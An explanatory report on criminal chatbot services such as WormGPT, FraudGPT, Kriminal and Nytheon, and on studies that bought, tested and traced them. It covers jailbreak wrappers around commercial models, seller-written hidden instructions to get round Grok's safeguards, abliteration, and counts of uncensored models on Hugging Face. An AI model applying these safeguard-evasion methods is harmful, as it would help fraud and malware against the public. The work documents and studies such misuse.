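# WormGPT, FraudGPT and other criminal chatbots, and what research shows about their use

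## The first reports on WormGPT and FraudGPT, and the adverts they relied on

WormGPT and FraudGPT were chatbots that sellers began advertising to criminals in the summer of 2023. The sellers promised help that ChatGPT and its commercial rivals would not give, whether with scam emails, malicious software or anything else a customer might ask for. Dozens of successors have followed, some under the same names. A criminal chatbot service is a product built on a language model and sold or offered to people who want help with crime. Security companies were the first to describe these services, and much of what the public has heard about them comes from adverts that the companies' researchers found on hacking forums.

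Sellers advertise these chatbots as having no safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. There are three ways to get a model that does not refuse, and writers on the subject often confuse them.

One option is to jailbreak a commercial model, which means using a prompt that gets it to answer despite its safeguards. The safeguards stay in place and the model still runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can study the jailbreak and block it. *Hype vs. Reality*, a 2023 report on criminal forums by the security company Trend Micro, describes a cycle in which OpenAI disables jailbreaks and forum members write new ones.

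Another way to build a criminal chatbot is to start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Users can change the model until it stops refusing requests, and the original developer cannot recall it. The result is called a safety-stripped model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, links their spread to the growing supply of open models on model-sharing sites like Hugging Face.

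The remaining way is to use a model that never had safeguards. Some developers have published models straight from the first stage of training, in which a model learns only to continue a text, so these models were never trained to refuse. The term "uncensored model" covers both these models and ones whose safeguards have been removed.

Neither a customer using the chat window nor a researcher who has only the advert can easily tell which of these is the backend model, the one that generates the replies. The difference matters because a jailbroken service can stop working whenever the provider blocks the jailbreak, while a downloaded model keeps working for as long as someone runs it. It also matters for judging the sellers, since building a new model is expensive and renaming an existing one costs almost nothing.

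### SlashNext's test of WormGPT

On 13 July 2023, the email security company SlashNext published a post about WormGPT by Daniel Kelley, a former criminal hacker working with its researchers. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* reprints it. Kelley wrote that the team got access to the tool through a forum often associated with cybercrime. He did not say how they arranged this or whether anyone paid.

Much of Kelley's description of the product comes from the seller. He stated as fact that WormGPT was based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, but wrote that it was "allegedly" trained on varied data with an emphasis on malware, and that its author kept the datasets secret. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, describes a forum thread from that same month in which a prospective buyer asked the seller which model he used and what he had trained it on, and the seller gave both of these answers.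 Both claims therefore seem to rest on the seller's word.

Kelley tested WormGPT on business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses by email as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. He told it to write an email pressing an account manager to pay a false invoice, and found the result "remarkably persuasive" and strategically cunning. His post mentions tests in the plural but describes only this one. It includes no comparable email from ChatGPT or a human fraudster, and no measure of how recipients would react. Two readers who commented on a later article that showed the same email thought it would fool nobody.

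That shows that WormGPT ran on a working model in July 2023 and would write a scam email on request. It doesn't support Kelley's larger conclusion that such tools are a significant threat even in the hands of novices, because no novice took part. The closest the post comes to evidence of criminals' own habits is a forum member's advice to write a scam email in one's native language, translate it and polish the result with an interface like ChatGPT. Following that advice didn't require WormGPT, and probably didn't require a jailbreak.

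Press accounts then altered the report. On the day it appeared, SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals are using custom ‘WormGPT’ for business email compromise attacks* (2023) described WormGPT as "initially developed in 2021", the date Kelley had given for GPT-J. This error makes WormGPT older than ChatGPT, the product it was meant to replace. The same article said hackers were already using WormGPT and significantly raising the success rate of their attacks, whereas Kelley had shown an email that his own team prompted WormGPT to write. Tech Newsday's *Anonymous hacker launches WormGPT* gave the correct date but dropped the word "allegedly", presenting the claim about malware training as fact. The headline of PC Gamer's later article, *'ChatGPT's evil twin' WormGPT is devoid of morals*, closely resembled the seller's pitch.

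Later accounts also differ on what kind of model WormGPT was. If the seller told the truth about using GPT-J, WormGPT was based on a model that never had safeguards, because EleutherAI, the research collective that published GPT-J, had not trained it to refuse requests. But in November 2025 CyberScoop called the original WormGPT a "jailbroken LLM", and a 2026 conference talk listed it among systems that criminals had built from scratch. These three accounts are incompatible, and each implies something different about what could have stopped WormGPT.

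### FraudGPT and its 3,000 sales

Twelve days after Kelley's post, Rakesh Krishnan, a researcher at the security company Netenrich, reported a second service, FraudGPT, which had been circulating since at least 22 July 2023. Its seller advertised it for writing targeted scam emails, making cracking tools and committing payment-card fraud. A subscription cost $200 a month or $1,700 a year. Krishnan cited "the promoted content" as his evidence that the tool could draft an email luring a victim into clicking a malicious link. Unlike Kelley's post, his report relied only on the advert, and he described no attempt to use the tool.

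The seller, who went by CanadianKingpin, claimed more than 3,000 confirmed sales and reviews, according to The Hacker News. Even at the lowest price, 3,000 subscriptions would have brought in $600,000, and the product had been visibly on the market for about three days. He may have counted everything he had ever sold, since he also claimed a long record on other criminal markets, or he may have made the number up. Outsiders could not check it, and they did not know which model the product used.

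Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* found FraudGPT's seller advertising three more products, DarkBERT, DarkBARD and DarkGPT. Schwartz (2023), in *Inside the Rise of ‘Dark’ AI Tools*, reports that the seller apparently withdrew all four on 3 August, less than two weeks after FraudGPT appeared. David Sancho and Vincenzo Ciancaglini of Trend Micro found promotional material and demonstration videos, but no concrete proof that any of the four worked. They thought the products might be scams, or "wrapper services" that passed customers' questions to a legitimate chatbot through stolen accounts and jailbreaks.

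Krishnan also gave WormGPT's launch date as 13 July 2023, the day SlashNext published its blog post. Other researchers put the launch in June or even March. The mistake is small, but it suggests that SlashNext's post had quickly become the reference point for another company's.

### Why WormGPT closed

On 8 August 2023 the journalist Brian Krebs published an interview with WormGPT's seller (Krebs on Security, 2023), a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who used the forum name "Last" and had earlier sold data-stealing malware. His original advert had offered an alternative to ChatGPT "that lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". Now he said that WormGPT was uncensored but not meant for crime, and that he was adding limits of his own. He had blocked ransomware, financial crime, drug trafficking and several other subjects. He was also working on blocking business email compromise, the one ability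 Kelley had demonstrated less than four weeks earlier, and requests for it already produced mostly incomplete answers.

WormGPT's seller confirmed to Krebs that it had used GPT-J since its launch and said it had roughly 200 paying customers. *Malla* (2024), a university study of these services, traced about $28,000 in payments to WormGPT and is the only outside check on his business. He also told Krebs that, apart from its large dataset, users would see no difference between WormGPT and other uncensored models or a jailbroken ChatGPT. In late July, though, he had been assuring forum members that it would write malware that most antivirus programs would miss. The adverts record only what he told customers, which differed from what he told the press.

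WormGPT closed within about a day of the interview. SOCRadar dates the closure to 8 August and Schwartz to around the 9th. In his farewell post, the seller blamed media attention, and SOCRadar counts over a hundred outlets that had covered WormGPT. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, a study of four criminal forums by another security company, quotes him as calling WormGPT "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and adding that a well-known jailbreak would work as well or better. Some buyers alleged that WormGPT had been a scam.

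His explanation is plausible because Krebs had just linked the forum name to a real person, but it was also convenient for someone whose customers were complaining. His remark about jailbreaks is a little more credible than his adverts because he had nothing left to sell by then, though he still had a reason to make the project sound harmless.

### The same kind of report in 2026

Three years later, reports on newer products rely on much the same kind of evidence. In August 2026, *Weaponized AI* (2026), by the security company Trellix, described MessiahGPT, which its operator was advertising on a criminal forum from $8 a month. The operator claimed to have trained a new model from scratch on unfiltered material, without reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training step based on people's ratings of answers that companies use partly to teach models to refuse requests. The listed uses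 ranged from ransomware to explosives. Trellix read the advert and established that the website was live. It called the technical claims "unverifiable from external observation", yet its heading presents MessiahGPT as a purpose-built criminal AI, and its text states that MessiahGPT is not a jailbreak of a commercial model.

The service offered 50 free queries without registration. A few would have shown whether it refused any requests, though not how it had been trained. A company may have legal reasons to avoid such a site, but Red Sky Alliance, which reviewed the findings, points out that Trellix reported no test of the functions and no confirmed attack that used them. The claim that the model was built from scratch is hard to believe at that price. Sancho and Ciancaglini estimated in 2023 that even a dedicated team would need months to make one customised model, and would then have to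 pay for the computers to run it.

Trellix had more than an advert for one service, APEX AI. Its seller had released a program, supposedly written by his AI, that exploits a known flaw in common software, and Trellix showed the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspect programs. Such a file can prove that the attack works, but not that a language model wrote the code.

Sophos researchers used the product they reported on, Luciferus, after spotting an advert for it on 24 August 2026. The seller claimed it had a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The company's own account is *Devil's advocate?*, and *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) gives the details. The forum advert listed tiers at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's website gave them different names and lower prices, from $22 to about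 $47. On the cheapest tier, the researchers asked for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer, and got source code with an explanation in Russian. They did not run the code, so they know only that Luciferus answers such a request, not how good the answer is. Kelley's experiment also consisted of one request and one reply, but Sophos wrote up its result more cautiously.

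Sophos also judged, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. That fits poorly with Markovic's statement that tools like Luciferus are built without safeguards from the start, because Alibaba trains its Qwen chat models to refuse harmful requests. If the guess is right, the "proprietary model" is a renamed copy of Qwen, and somebody probably removed its safeguards or found a prompt that gets round them.

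In June 2026 Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, made the largest recent claim about the whole market. She told a London security conference that posts mentioning AI tools had risen from 38 in December to 1,486 in February, a 39-fold increase. Her team had analysed 4,000 entries from 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five underground markets, according to Muncaster (2026) in *Infosecurity Europe*. Muncaster does not mention any test of the products.

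A count of posts is a weak measure of a market, because one seller with a bot can post the same offer hundreds of times, and Kaiser says automated accounts did much of the selling. The starting count of 38 is also oddly low for a trade that had been advertising since 2023, so part of the increase could come from how Halcyon collected the posts. Most of the offers were for jailbroken or stolen accounts with ordinary AI services, at prices from ten cents. Kaiser put WormGPT in a category that mixed retrained models, commercial models with their limits removed and models built from scratch. By then, WormGPT was only a brand. CSO Online (2026), reporting the same research, notes that several operators used the name and that some took payments and delivered nothing. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes it as vanishingly unlikely that any of these successors shares anything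 with the original.

### What an advert is evidence of

Adverts are decent evidence of supply. They show that somebody is offering a service, what he charges, and which crimes he expects customers to care about. They are also some evidence of demand, since sellers don't usually keep advertising if nobody buys. Trellix reasons that a service called DarkGPT was presumably earning enough to be worth the effort, because its operator kept reposting his advert. But a fraud that delivers nothing can also earn enough. Repeated adverts therefore suggest that criminals will pay for the promise of an uncensored model, but don't show whether they get one.

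In December 2026, researchers obtained one service's leaked source code and found that it lacked features its advert had promised. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and a group at ITMO University examined the code, and Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports their findings. The service ran on an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to play the part of an AI without limits, and composed its answers from public articles on cybersecurity. The advertised port scanner and generator of viruses that alter their own code did not exist. More than 4,000 people had registered, and about 200 had paid. A report based on the advert would have listed the virus generator among the service's capabilities.

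Harm is even harder to establish. Sophos wrote in 2023 that it was unknown how much WormGPT had helped with any real attack. To find out, someone would have to identify a victim, obtain the message and have a reason to connect it to WormGPT, and well-written scam emails don't show which tool wrote them.

The companies that published these reports sell defences against the threats they describe. Kelley's post ends by offering a demonstration of SlashNext's email filter, and Trellix recommends its own AI product among the remedies. This commercial interest matters even if nobody lied, because a company selling an email filter will test whether a chatbot can write a scam email but has little reason to check whether ChatGPT writes the same one. The interest shows most in the conclusions, which tend to present what the chatbots could do as what they already do.

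In fairness, these companies are often the only ones looking. Trellix argues that watching the forums lets defenders prepare for tools before they meet them, and the timing partly supports this. WormGPT was on sale for a few months at most, less time than an academic paper usually takes to appear, and without Kelley's post there might be no outside record of what it did while it ran. Not all security companies exaggerate. Trend Micro, Sophos and Positive Technologies also sell security products, yet they produced most of the sceptical findings here, by searching the forums for proof that the chatbots worked, reading buyers' complaints or examining leaked code.

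## Buying and testing the services

Zilong Lin and three colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington were the first to check the adverts systematically by obtaining the products. They published their results in 2024 as *Malla*, their name for malicious applications built on language models. The university's ethics board approved the purchases. Under its guidelines, the team asked each seller for a free sample before paying and did not try to identify anyone.

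### What the researchers could buy

Lin and colleagues searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for 145 terms related to language models and collected 13,353 listings, dating from November 2022 to October 2023. They sorted the listings with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand. Only 25 listings, about one in 530, offered a criminal chatbot service, and they covered 14 services. Lin and colleagues describe rapid growth, from two listings to 12 during July and August 2023. But one vendor posted 11 of the 25, so much of that growth may have been one person's advertising.

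The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by paying. They also paid for WormGPT and FraudGPT, the best-known products on the market, and for BLACKHATGPT, but received nothing. The websites for all three had promised to email access once the payment cleared. The seller of DarkBERT turned the researchers away after they asked what it could do.

The failed purchases don't prove that WormGPT never worked, since SlashNext's tester had used it. But other buyers complained on forums that they had paid for WormGPT and got nothing, and users reported scams involving FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD. The evidence for FraudGPT is the weakest, because Netenrich had seen only its advert and the one research team that tried to buy it lost its money. The study's test results are also limited to services that sellers delivered.

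The team then traced other buyers' payments to two cryptocurrency addresses dedicated to WormGPT, which took in $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. About two thirds of that period came after WormGPT's announced closure on 8 August. WormGPT's shop page was still online in June 2024. The pages the researchers list for WormGPT include a shop for a "WormGPT v4", so some of the money may have gone to an imitator.

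The amounts are odd too. The 27 Bitcoin payments averaged about $990 and the 57 payments in Ethereum's currency about $27, while the listed price was €109 a month. These averages don't look like monthly subscriptions, although Lin and colleagues write that the payments matched the selling prices. A few large sales might explain the Bitcoin figure. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, a report for the security company Cato Networks, puts the price of a private installation at around €5,000. The total is good evidence that people paid for something sold as WormGPT, but it doesn't establish how many of them received a chatbot.

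### The free projects

The team also collected 198 free projects from Poe and FlowGPT, two sites where anyone can publish a chatbot by writing instructions for an existing model. It searched the sites for relevant keywords, kept the projects whose descriptions had been flagged by a not-safe-for-work text filter, and sent them malicious requests. It counted a project if at least one of three replies contained code that compiled, an email that was easy to read or a web page that loaded.

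This standard is easy to meet, and it measures what a chatbot will do rather than why somebody made it. A role-play character that writes malware when pushed could count alongside a bot made for hackers. The projects on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones, a difference the researchers call alarming. But people also want unrestricted chatbots for sex, jokes and fiction, and the usage counts don't separate these users from criminals.

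### Which models did the work

WolfGPT and Evil-GPT came as source code, so the researchers could read which model each program called. XXXGPT had a demo on Poe, where the hosting page lists the model. For services with their own websites, the researchers recorded the data passing between browser and server. In EscapeGPT's traffic, they found the name GPT-3.5 next to a setting labelled "jailbreak".

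The team was still not certain which models three of the services used, so it trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to recognise models by their answers. The team put 20 requests for malicious code to six candidate models, six times each at 21 different settings for randomness, and got 15,114 usable answers. In tests, the classifier identified the correct model about 87% of the time. It had no option for "none of these", so it would have matched an unknown model to the most similar candidate. However, its results agreed with the other clues. For DarkGPT, the classifier picked the model named in the service's chat window, and for FreedomGPT, it picked the one named in the code repository.

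The table sets out what the team found, with two of its test results.

| Service | Price | What did the work | Malicious code that compiled | Phishing emails both readable and missed by a spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 29% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 11% | 0% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 0% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5, jailbroken | 5% | 0% |
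| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5, jailbroken | 67% | 25% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 67% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | 27% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | 13% |

Two of the nine were therefore just jailbreak prompts. Of the other seven, three ran on GPT-3.5, three on older OpenAI models and one on an open-weight model. EscapeGPT's traffic, the classifier's result and a partly recovered jailbreak prompt all indicate that it used GPT-3.5, although a summary table in the paper lists it under uncensored models.

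Lin and colleagues class the two Davinci models as uncensored, and WolfGPT and Evil-GPT used them without any jailbreak. But the models ran only on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could withdraw them. When it retired both on 4 January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. Only FreedomGPT used a model that nobody could withdraw, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 without Meta's restrictions.

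By March 2024, BadGPT and EscapeGPT had also gone offline, leaving four of the nine services the team had tested. But 24 of the 25 listings were still up, so counting adverts that month would have shown almost no decline in the market.

Among the 198 free projects, 174 used GPT-3.5, 16 used versions of Anthropic's Claude and six used GPT-4. The other two used Pygmalion-13B, an uncensored open-weight model descended from Meta's first Llama, which had no training to refuse. Across the paid services and free projects, three of 207 products ran on an uncensored open-weight model. That figure partly reflects which models were available, because people who publish on Poe and FlowGPT choose from the models those sites offer, most of which were commercial. The nine paid services are a better guide to what sellers chose, but the sample is small. The same research group later counted uncensored models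 on public hubs.

Some customers were also paying for what they could have got for free. The researchers found 96 publicly posted jailbreak prompts that still worked on GPT-3.5. On average, code from the services they tested was more similar to the output of those prompts than to code from rival services. In one pair, the two programs differed only in their comments.

### How good the output was

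For the quality tests, the team put 31 requests to each service, three times each. The requests came from the sellers' own adverts, so they were jobs the sellers had chosen to show off. Even so, code from the best service, EscapeGPT, compiled only 67% of the time. Price was no guide to quality, as XXXGPT cost $90 a month and its code compiled 5% of the time.

FreedomGPT, the only service built on an open-weight model, returned code for 90% of the coding requests, but just 21% of its answers compiled. EscapeGPT returned code less often, but the share that compiled was three times as high. In 2023, at least, a better model with a working jailbreak was more useful to a programmer than a model that didn't refuse.

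Compiling shows only that a computer can turn the code into a program, so two security professionals reviewed 30 samples that had compiled and escaped detection on VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus products. Four were harmless, and the other 26 had malicious functions such as deleting files or stealing browser cookies. Escaping detection was probably easy, because the code was new and antivirus products rely heavily on recognising known malware.

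In the hardest test, the services wrote 50 programs meant to exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, which is call-centre software. Twenty-two compiled, but none worked. Only five of the 22 contained the right kind of attack, and most of the others just printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. The team also tried 39 compiled programs, including 17 written for a third flaw, on training software that is vulnerable by design. Seven of them worked, so the services could reproduce a textbook attack, though they couldn't adapt one to a real target.

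To test the chatbots' phishing, Lin and colleagues showed 83 paid online participants a mix of phishing emails written by the chatbots, phishing emails from before GPT-3.5 and genuine emails. Participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails and 69% of the older, human-written ones. The gap was wider for phishing websites, at 73% against 58%.

SlashNext's report on WormGPT lacked this comparison, which gives no sign that the chatbots wrote more convincing phishing emails than people did. But participants also mistook 93 of 250 genuine emails for phishing (37%, though the paper prints 39.2%), so some of their success in spotting phishing came from general suspicion. The emails had no sender addresses or working links, which people normally use to judge a message. The requests given to the chatbots came from adverts, which tended towards crude demands to verify an account or transfer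 money, so a fraudster who wrote his own requests might have got better results.

### Looking for the output in real attacks

The team also looked for signs that criminals had used the services' output. Nobody had previously submitted its malware samples to VirusTotal. It compared its phishing emails with 71 real ones and its phishing pages with 36,343 real ones, all dating from after GPT-3.5's release. The closest email had a similarity score of 0.64 and the closest page 0.84, both below the 0.9 threshold the team had set for a possible match.

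This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services, because the search would probably have found nothing even if they had used all nine every day. Seventy-one emails are a tiny sample of the world's phishing. The sample of web pages is much larger, but the team used only five requests to generate the phishing pages it compared them with. The malware check could find only exact copies, and a language model rarely writes the same program twice.

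All these products date from 2023, and models are now far stronger. In May 2026 Google reported the first attacker it had identified using a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and developing one is much harder than the task all nine services failed. The 2023 scores for code and phishing therefore don't show what a customer can get today. The team's findings about backend models may be less outdated, and later investigators have examined the workings of enough services to check them.

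### Services sold since 2024

Simonovich got access to two Telegram chatbots that different sellers had launched under the WormGPT name, one in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Both produced a phishing email and a script for stealing Windows passwords on request. He then used jailbreak techniques to find out which models they ran on. According to its replies, the newer one ran on Grok, the commercial model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It also disclosed the hidden instructions its seller had written to get round Grok's safeguards. A few days later, the seller had changed the instructions and added an order not to reveal them.

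In hidden instructions, the seller told the older chatbot not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model". Mixtral is one of Mistral's open-weight models. Simonovich also cites technical details of Mixtral's design that the chatbot recited, but those details are public, so a different model could repeat them. The hidden instructions are better evidence because the seller wrote them for his own use and had no reason to name the wrong model. Simonovich adds that the seller probably retrained the model on criminal material, but he shows no evidence of this.

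The seller of Xanthorox advertised it as a custom AI running on their own computers, but in February 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. Google could see the accounts Xanthorox was using, which outside researchers could not, and shut them down. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another seller, known as Trim, built a commercial network-probing tool on jailbroken Claude models. Some sellers disclose the underlying model, such as the one described in Help Net Security's *DIG AI*, who announced that the service was based on "ChatGPT Turbo".

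In August 2026, ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* showed that Kriminal is a jailbreak wrapped around other companies' models, which it reaches over the internet. Its seller had told a criminal forum that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown, part of the security company Malwarebytes, read the code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser. The code lists Grok as the main engine and links to the page where the operators top up their xAI credit. Kriminal also rents Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 through a reseller and offers Claude for long documents, though the code doesn't show how it gets Claude. Llama 3.3 is an open-weight model, but the reseller can still cut off Kriminal's access to it.

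When ThreatDown's researchers asked Kriminal to drop its persona, it identified itself as Grok 4, but the code lists versions of Grok 3. ThreatDown rightly treated the chatbot's answer as only suggestive. Subscriptions run from $12.99 to $99 a month. ThreatDown calls Kriminal one of the most popular tools of its kind, but the site's own figures of 18,400 messages and 2,300 active users average eight messages per user. The report describes no test of how often the jailbreak succeeds. ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because each supplier sees only its own part of the service. That seems too pessimistic, because Kriminal depends on one company for most of its answers. Its operators could presumably open another account, though.

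Nytheon AI, which Cato found on the Tor network in 2025, is the main exception to this dependence on rented models. In *Uncovering Nytheon AI*, Simonovich (2025) identified six models behind it, all of them altered or repackaged open-weight models that the operators ran themselves. One was a version of Llama 3.2 that, as SC Media reports, somebody had published on Hugging Face for uncensored fiction and role-play. It had been abliterated, meaning that its maker had edited out the tendency to refuse without retraining the model. A hobbyist seems to have removed the safeguards in this case, although Simonovich writes of criminals doing so. The operators still gave five of the six models the same long instruction to ignore safety rules, and left the sixth largely untouched so that they could appear legitimate.

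The service whose leaked code Positive Technologies examined also ran on an open-weight model. It may have been Mistral-7B, which CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) lists among its keywords. Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023 that anyone can download for free. Kommersant gives prices of $60 to $700 for access to general-purpose models disguised as hacking tools.

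So sellers have continued to relabel other people's models. In these seven later cases (the two new WormGPTs, Xanthorox, Trim's tool, Kriminal, Nytheon and the service with the leaked code), nobody found a model that the seller had built. Three of the seven ran mainly on open-weight models, compared with one of the nine services that Lin's team obtained. Seven cases that security companies chose to publish can't establish a trend, but they make it unsafe to assume that a commercial provider can always switch these services off.

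The published cases may also exaggerate how common relabelling is. Investigators can recognise a renamed model by comparing it with the original, but a new model would match nothing and might never be reported. The cost of training is the better reason to think new models are rare. Simonovich estimates that training one from scratch costs tens of millions of dollars, around a thousand times what WormGPT's two addresses received.

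## Counting uncensored models on public hubs

Some criminal chatbot services, such as Nytheon AI, have used models that anyone can download for free. A count of uncensored models on public hubs therefore gives some idea of what criminals could run without paying a seller. Zilong Lin and three colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (August 2025). Lin also led the study that bought and tested the 2023 services.

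### How the researchers reached 11,598

Installing a model and sending it harmful requests shows whether it refuses them, but this is too slow for checking every model on a large hub. Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and each took at least ten minutes to install, so one computer would have needed more than 13 years to install them all. Reading the makers' descriptions is quicker, but many descriptions don't mention safeguards.

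The team instead looked at which models each one was built from. Most models on a hub are made by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on chosen examples), merging it with another, or compressing it to run on a cheaper computer. The creator often names the parent model and the training data on the new model's page. If the parent was uncensored and the training data was toxic, the new model is probably uncensored too, even if its creator doesn't label it that way.

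Lin and colleagues gathered 17,104 models, mostly by searching Hugging Face for 15 words such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). They built a graph linking each model to its training data and the models it was derived from. They then labelled 1,218 models known as uncensored and 1,218 whose publishers described training them for safety. Using these examples, they trained a neural network to label the rest based on each model's description and its relatives in the graph. It classed about two thirds of the models in the graph as uncensored. That share doesn't apply to Hugging Face as a whole, because the team searched specifically for uncensored models.

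The network correctly classified 98.9% of the labelled models held back for testing, compared with 74% for a simple keyword search. These were the easier cases, though, because someone had already stated what the models were. One mistake was classifying Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta had trained for safety, as uncensored, apparently because the model's page carried a warning about its output.

The researchers also tested some of the models directly. They report sampling 84 at random and finding all of them uncensored, but their description of the method suggests a smaller random sample. They drew 48 models, 12 for each of four ways of making one, and then added the parents of those 48, so the other 36 uncensored models must have been parents. Each model received 55 harmful requests. The uncensored models answered 69% without a recognisable refusal, so they still refused almost a third, while 22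 models classed as having safeguards answered 23%.

### Models that never had safeguards

The count covers both models whose safeguards were removed and models that never had any. The second group includes GPT-J and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most downloaded model on the list at almost 20 million downloads.

None of the ten most downloaded models started out with safeguards that someone later removed. Two of them, Zephyr and StarChat, came from Hugging Face's own researchers. Together, the ten account for about 47% of all downloads of the 11,598 models, based on the average given in the study. Its most striking download figures therefore mainly describe popular general-purpose models.

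The study doesn't report what share of the models were safety-stripped, and its figures aren't enough to calculate it. The figures do show how people made the models and how a small sample of each type compared with its parent models.

| How people made the model | Number in the count | Harmful requests the sampled models answered | Harmful requests their parents answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing another model | 8,647 | 68% | 72% |
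| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | 78% | 21% |
| Merging models | 744 | 66% | 62% |
| Abliteration | 548 | 68% | 13% |

The parent models of the fine-tuned and abliterated models refused most requests, which suggests that many models in these two groups were safety-stripped. But the 12 models sampled from each group are too few to estimate the share reliably. Compressed and merged models mostly inherited their behaviour, and the study doesn't trace how many descend from safety-stripped models rather than from models like Mistral-7B. Only the abliterated models, about 5% of the total, are clearly safety-stripped.

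Three quarters of the count are compressed copies, and one popular model can have many of them. Without these copies, about 2,950 models remain.

Downloads are a poor measure of crime as well. The counter records file requests, so a company whose servers fetch the same model every night adds far more to it than a fraudster who downloads the model once, even if the fraudster then uses it for years. The makers' stated purposes are a little more informative. Keywords on the models' pages pointed to sexual role-play for 3,446 models and to offensive cybersecurity for 413, or under 4%. The study's list of ten "malicious functionalities" includes medical advice but not fraud or phishing, the main selling points of WormGPT and FraudGPT.

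### What people built with the models

To see how the models were used, the team looked at 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services. It narrowed these to 188 that appeared to offer uncensored text, and identified the backend models for 65 of them from settings pages, user discussions and network traffic. Of these 65, 52 used at least one uncensored open-weight model, though most of the 52 also offered models with safeguards or commercial models such as GPT-4o.

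Sexual role-play was the most common service, available on 37 of the 52 sites. Fifteen offered uncensored chat, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and eight offered sexual stories; some sites offered more than one of these services. On 29 of the role-play sites, the researchers found characters that could be used for role-play involving child sexual abuse. This is the gravest misuse in the study, and it gets little attention in reports on WormGPT and its successors. Sexual services were prominent partly because two of the seven directories the researchers used list only sexual chatbots.

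The team also found 229 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used uncensored models. It judged most of them benign and 14 malicious. Eleven of the malicious projects were for sexual role-play, three were for sexual stories, and none was for hacking.

The study's abstract nevertheless links uncensored models to "hundreds of malicious applications". Its table lists 57 (43 websites and the 14 GitHub projects). Reaching 57 requires counting all sexual role-play as cybercrime, although role-play about adults is legal in many countries. Ten of the 57 offered hacking help.

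The clearest link to criminals comes from three hacking forums, where the team found 32 listings that referred to uncensored open-weight models. Twenty promoted applications, including WormGPT. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to run a model on your own computer as a free substitute for services like WormGPT and FraudGPT. One user shared a program for a private "DarkGPT" and recommended models to use with it.

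A criminal who follows such a guide pays no seller and depends on no provider, so neither adverts nor test purchases would reveal the activity. The guides are the best sign of this kind of misuse in the study. But there are only 12 listings, and the researchers don't report whether anyone followed the instructions or got anything useful from the result. One ransomware group is known to have shared an abliterated model, which is closer to evidence of use than a guide on a public forum.

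### Newer counts

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a later count by the security company 10a Labs, leaves out models that never had safeguards. It covers uploads to Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026 and identifies 3,471 original safety-stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies. Merged models and training datasets bring the total to 12,360. This is close to Lin's figure, but the two can't be used to measure growth because they cover different periods and define their subject differently. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to do the sorting in a single pass, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements.

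The new count does show a large rise in production. Before November 2025, people published about 89 original safety-stripped models a month. After a free program reduced abliteration to one command, the rate rose to about 338. New GitHub projects that used or recommended uncensored models also rose, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 by late 2025, but that rise began months before the program appeared. 10a Labs links the increase in projects to software that had made models easier to install. If that is right, the number of models on a hub is a poor guide even to how many applications people build with them.

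10a Labs classed 411 of 1,643 GitHub projects (25%) as explicitly malicious, while Lin's team had earlier classed 14 of 229 (6%) that way. Hacking may have become more common in the meantime, since 257 of the newer projects were cybersecurity tools. But 10a Labs also included projects that only recommended an uncensored model. It defined as malicious any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, and only nine projects were dedicated malware generators.

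Two other counts came out lower. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) examined 8,608 Hugging Face repositories, the pages that hold a model's files. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 6,500 models had tags indicating they were uncensored. This figure leaves out models whose uploaders didn't tag them that way. The tagged models are also a small part of the hub, which holds over 3 million models according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026).

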